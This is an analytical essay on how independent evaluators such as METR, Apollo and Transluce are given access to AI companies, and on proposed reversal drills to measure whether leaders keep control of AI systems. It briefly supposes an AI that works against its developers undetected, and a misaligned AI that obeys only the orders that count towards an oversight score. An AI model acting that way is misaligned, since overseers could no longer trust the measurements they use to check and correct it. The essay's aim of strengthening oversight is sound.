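Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's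 findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

For example, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

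Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture to evaluate it and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

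OpenAI's program began later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's internal chat, and the engagements are short. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behavior in one large training run. Apollo's team of six has four months to study whether models could work against their developers undetected.

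Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also approve the members of many of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

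These assessments could improve public knowledge of what AI models do, but they would leave the cells about leaders mostly empty, because no assessor has published a plan to measure whether an executive's orders take effect. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The closest is a follow-on that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

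To fill the cells for AI companies, an evaluator would need four kinds of access:

- dated records of what executives ordered and what happened next, including proposals they dropped after AI advice
- permission to plant errors and run reversal drills without warning the staff
- private conversations with employees whom the evaluator picks
- the right to publish the counts

Reporting the results of reversals should be easier to agree on than access to training methods, because a statement that an AI company completed 17 of 20 reversals within a day would give a competitor almost nothing to copy.

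Evaluators would also need more time and people. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In an investigation into whether people still control AI systems, people should check a random sample of the conclusions reached by the investigation's own AI agents.

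In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, with no enforcement and no uniform rules for evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November program as support for its commitments under the accord. A law could go further by letting someone other than the company choose the auditor, guaranteeing access to executives' records and requiring publication of the results.

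Courts can already compel companies to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. These are allegations, so they don't belong in the table as findings. But if the case goes ahead, internal emails may show when executives learned of each incident and what they ordered, which is the evidence required for the reversal test.

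None of the evaluators has access to governments. National audit offices, parliamentary committees and public inquiries are better placed, and some, including Poland's audit office and Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, have already done similar work. To test a president's control, such a body would need her dated orders and the AI system's advice on each one. It would also have to be independent of her, since a president consolidating power would have good reason to stop the study.

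### When an indicator becomes a target

Once people know an indicator will affect their reputation or their freedom to operate, they have a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and all the indicators in the table are vulnerable to it. A ministry could raise its review rate by having officials study thousands of parking permits. A company could choose easy operations for its reversal drills. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may have strong economic incentives to delegate authority to AI regardless of the spirit, or even the letter, of rules requiring human oversight.

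Leaders who exaggerate or play down their control in public would have the same reasons to distort these results, and a misaligned AI system might obey only the orders that count towards the score.

The investigator can publish how each test works while keeping the dates and cases secret until afterwards. She can also keep part of the test out of the published score. Suppose she runs 50 drills on operations that everyone knows she will test and 50 on others she picks in secret. In the first year, 80 percent succeed in each group. Three years later, 96 percent of the known drills succeed and 78 percent of the secret ones do. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the organization has learned to pass the known test while its leaders' control over other operations has stayed about the same.

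Secrecy would require citizens to trust an investigator whose cases they can't see. She can reduce how much they have to take on trust by publishing the old cases each year, replacing them with new ones, and letting a second investigator recheck a sample. Avoiding large automatic penalties tied to a score would also help. If one failed drill could shut down a company, its executives would put their effort into never failing a drill, and the investigator would stop learning anything from the drills.
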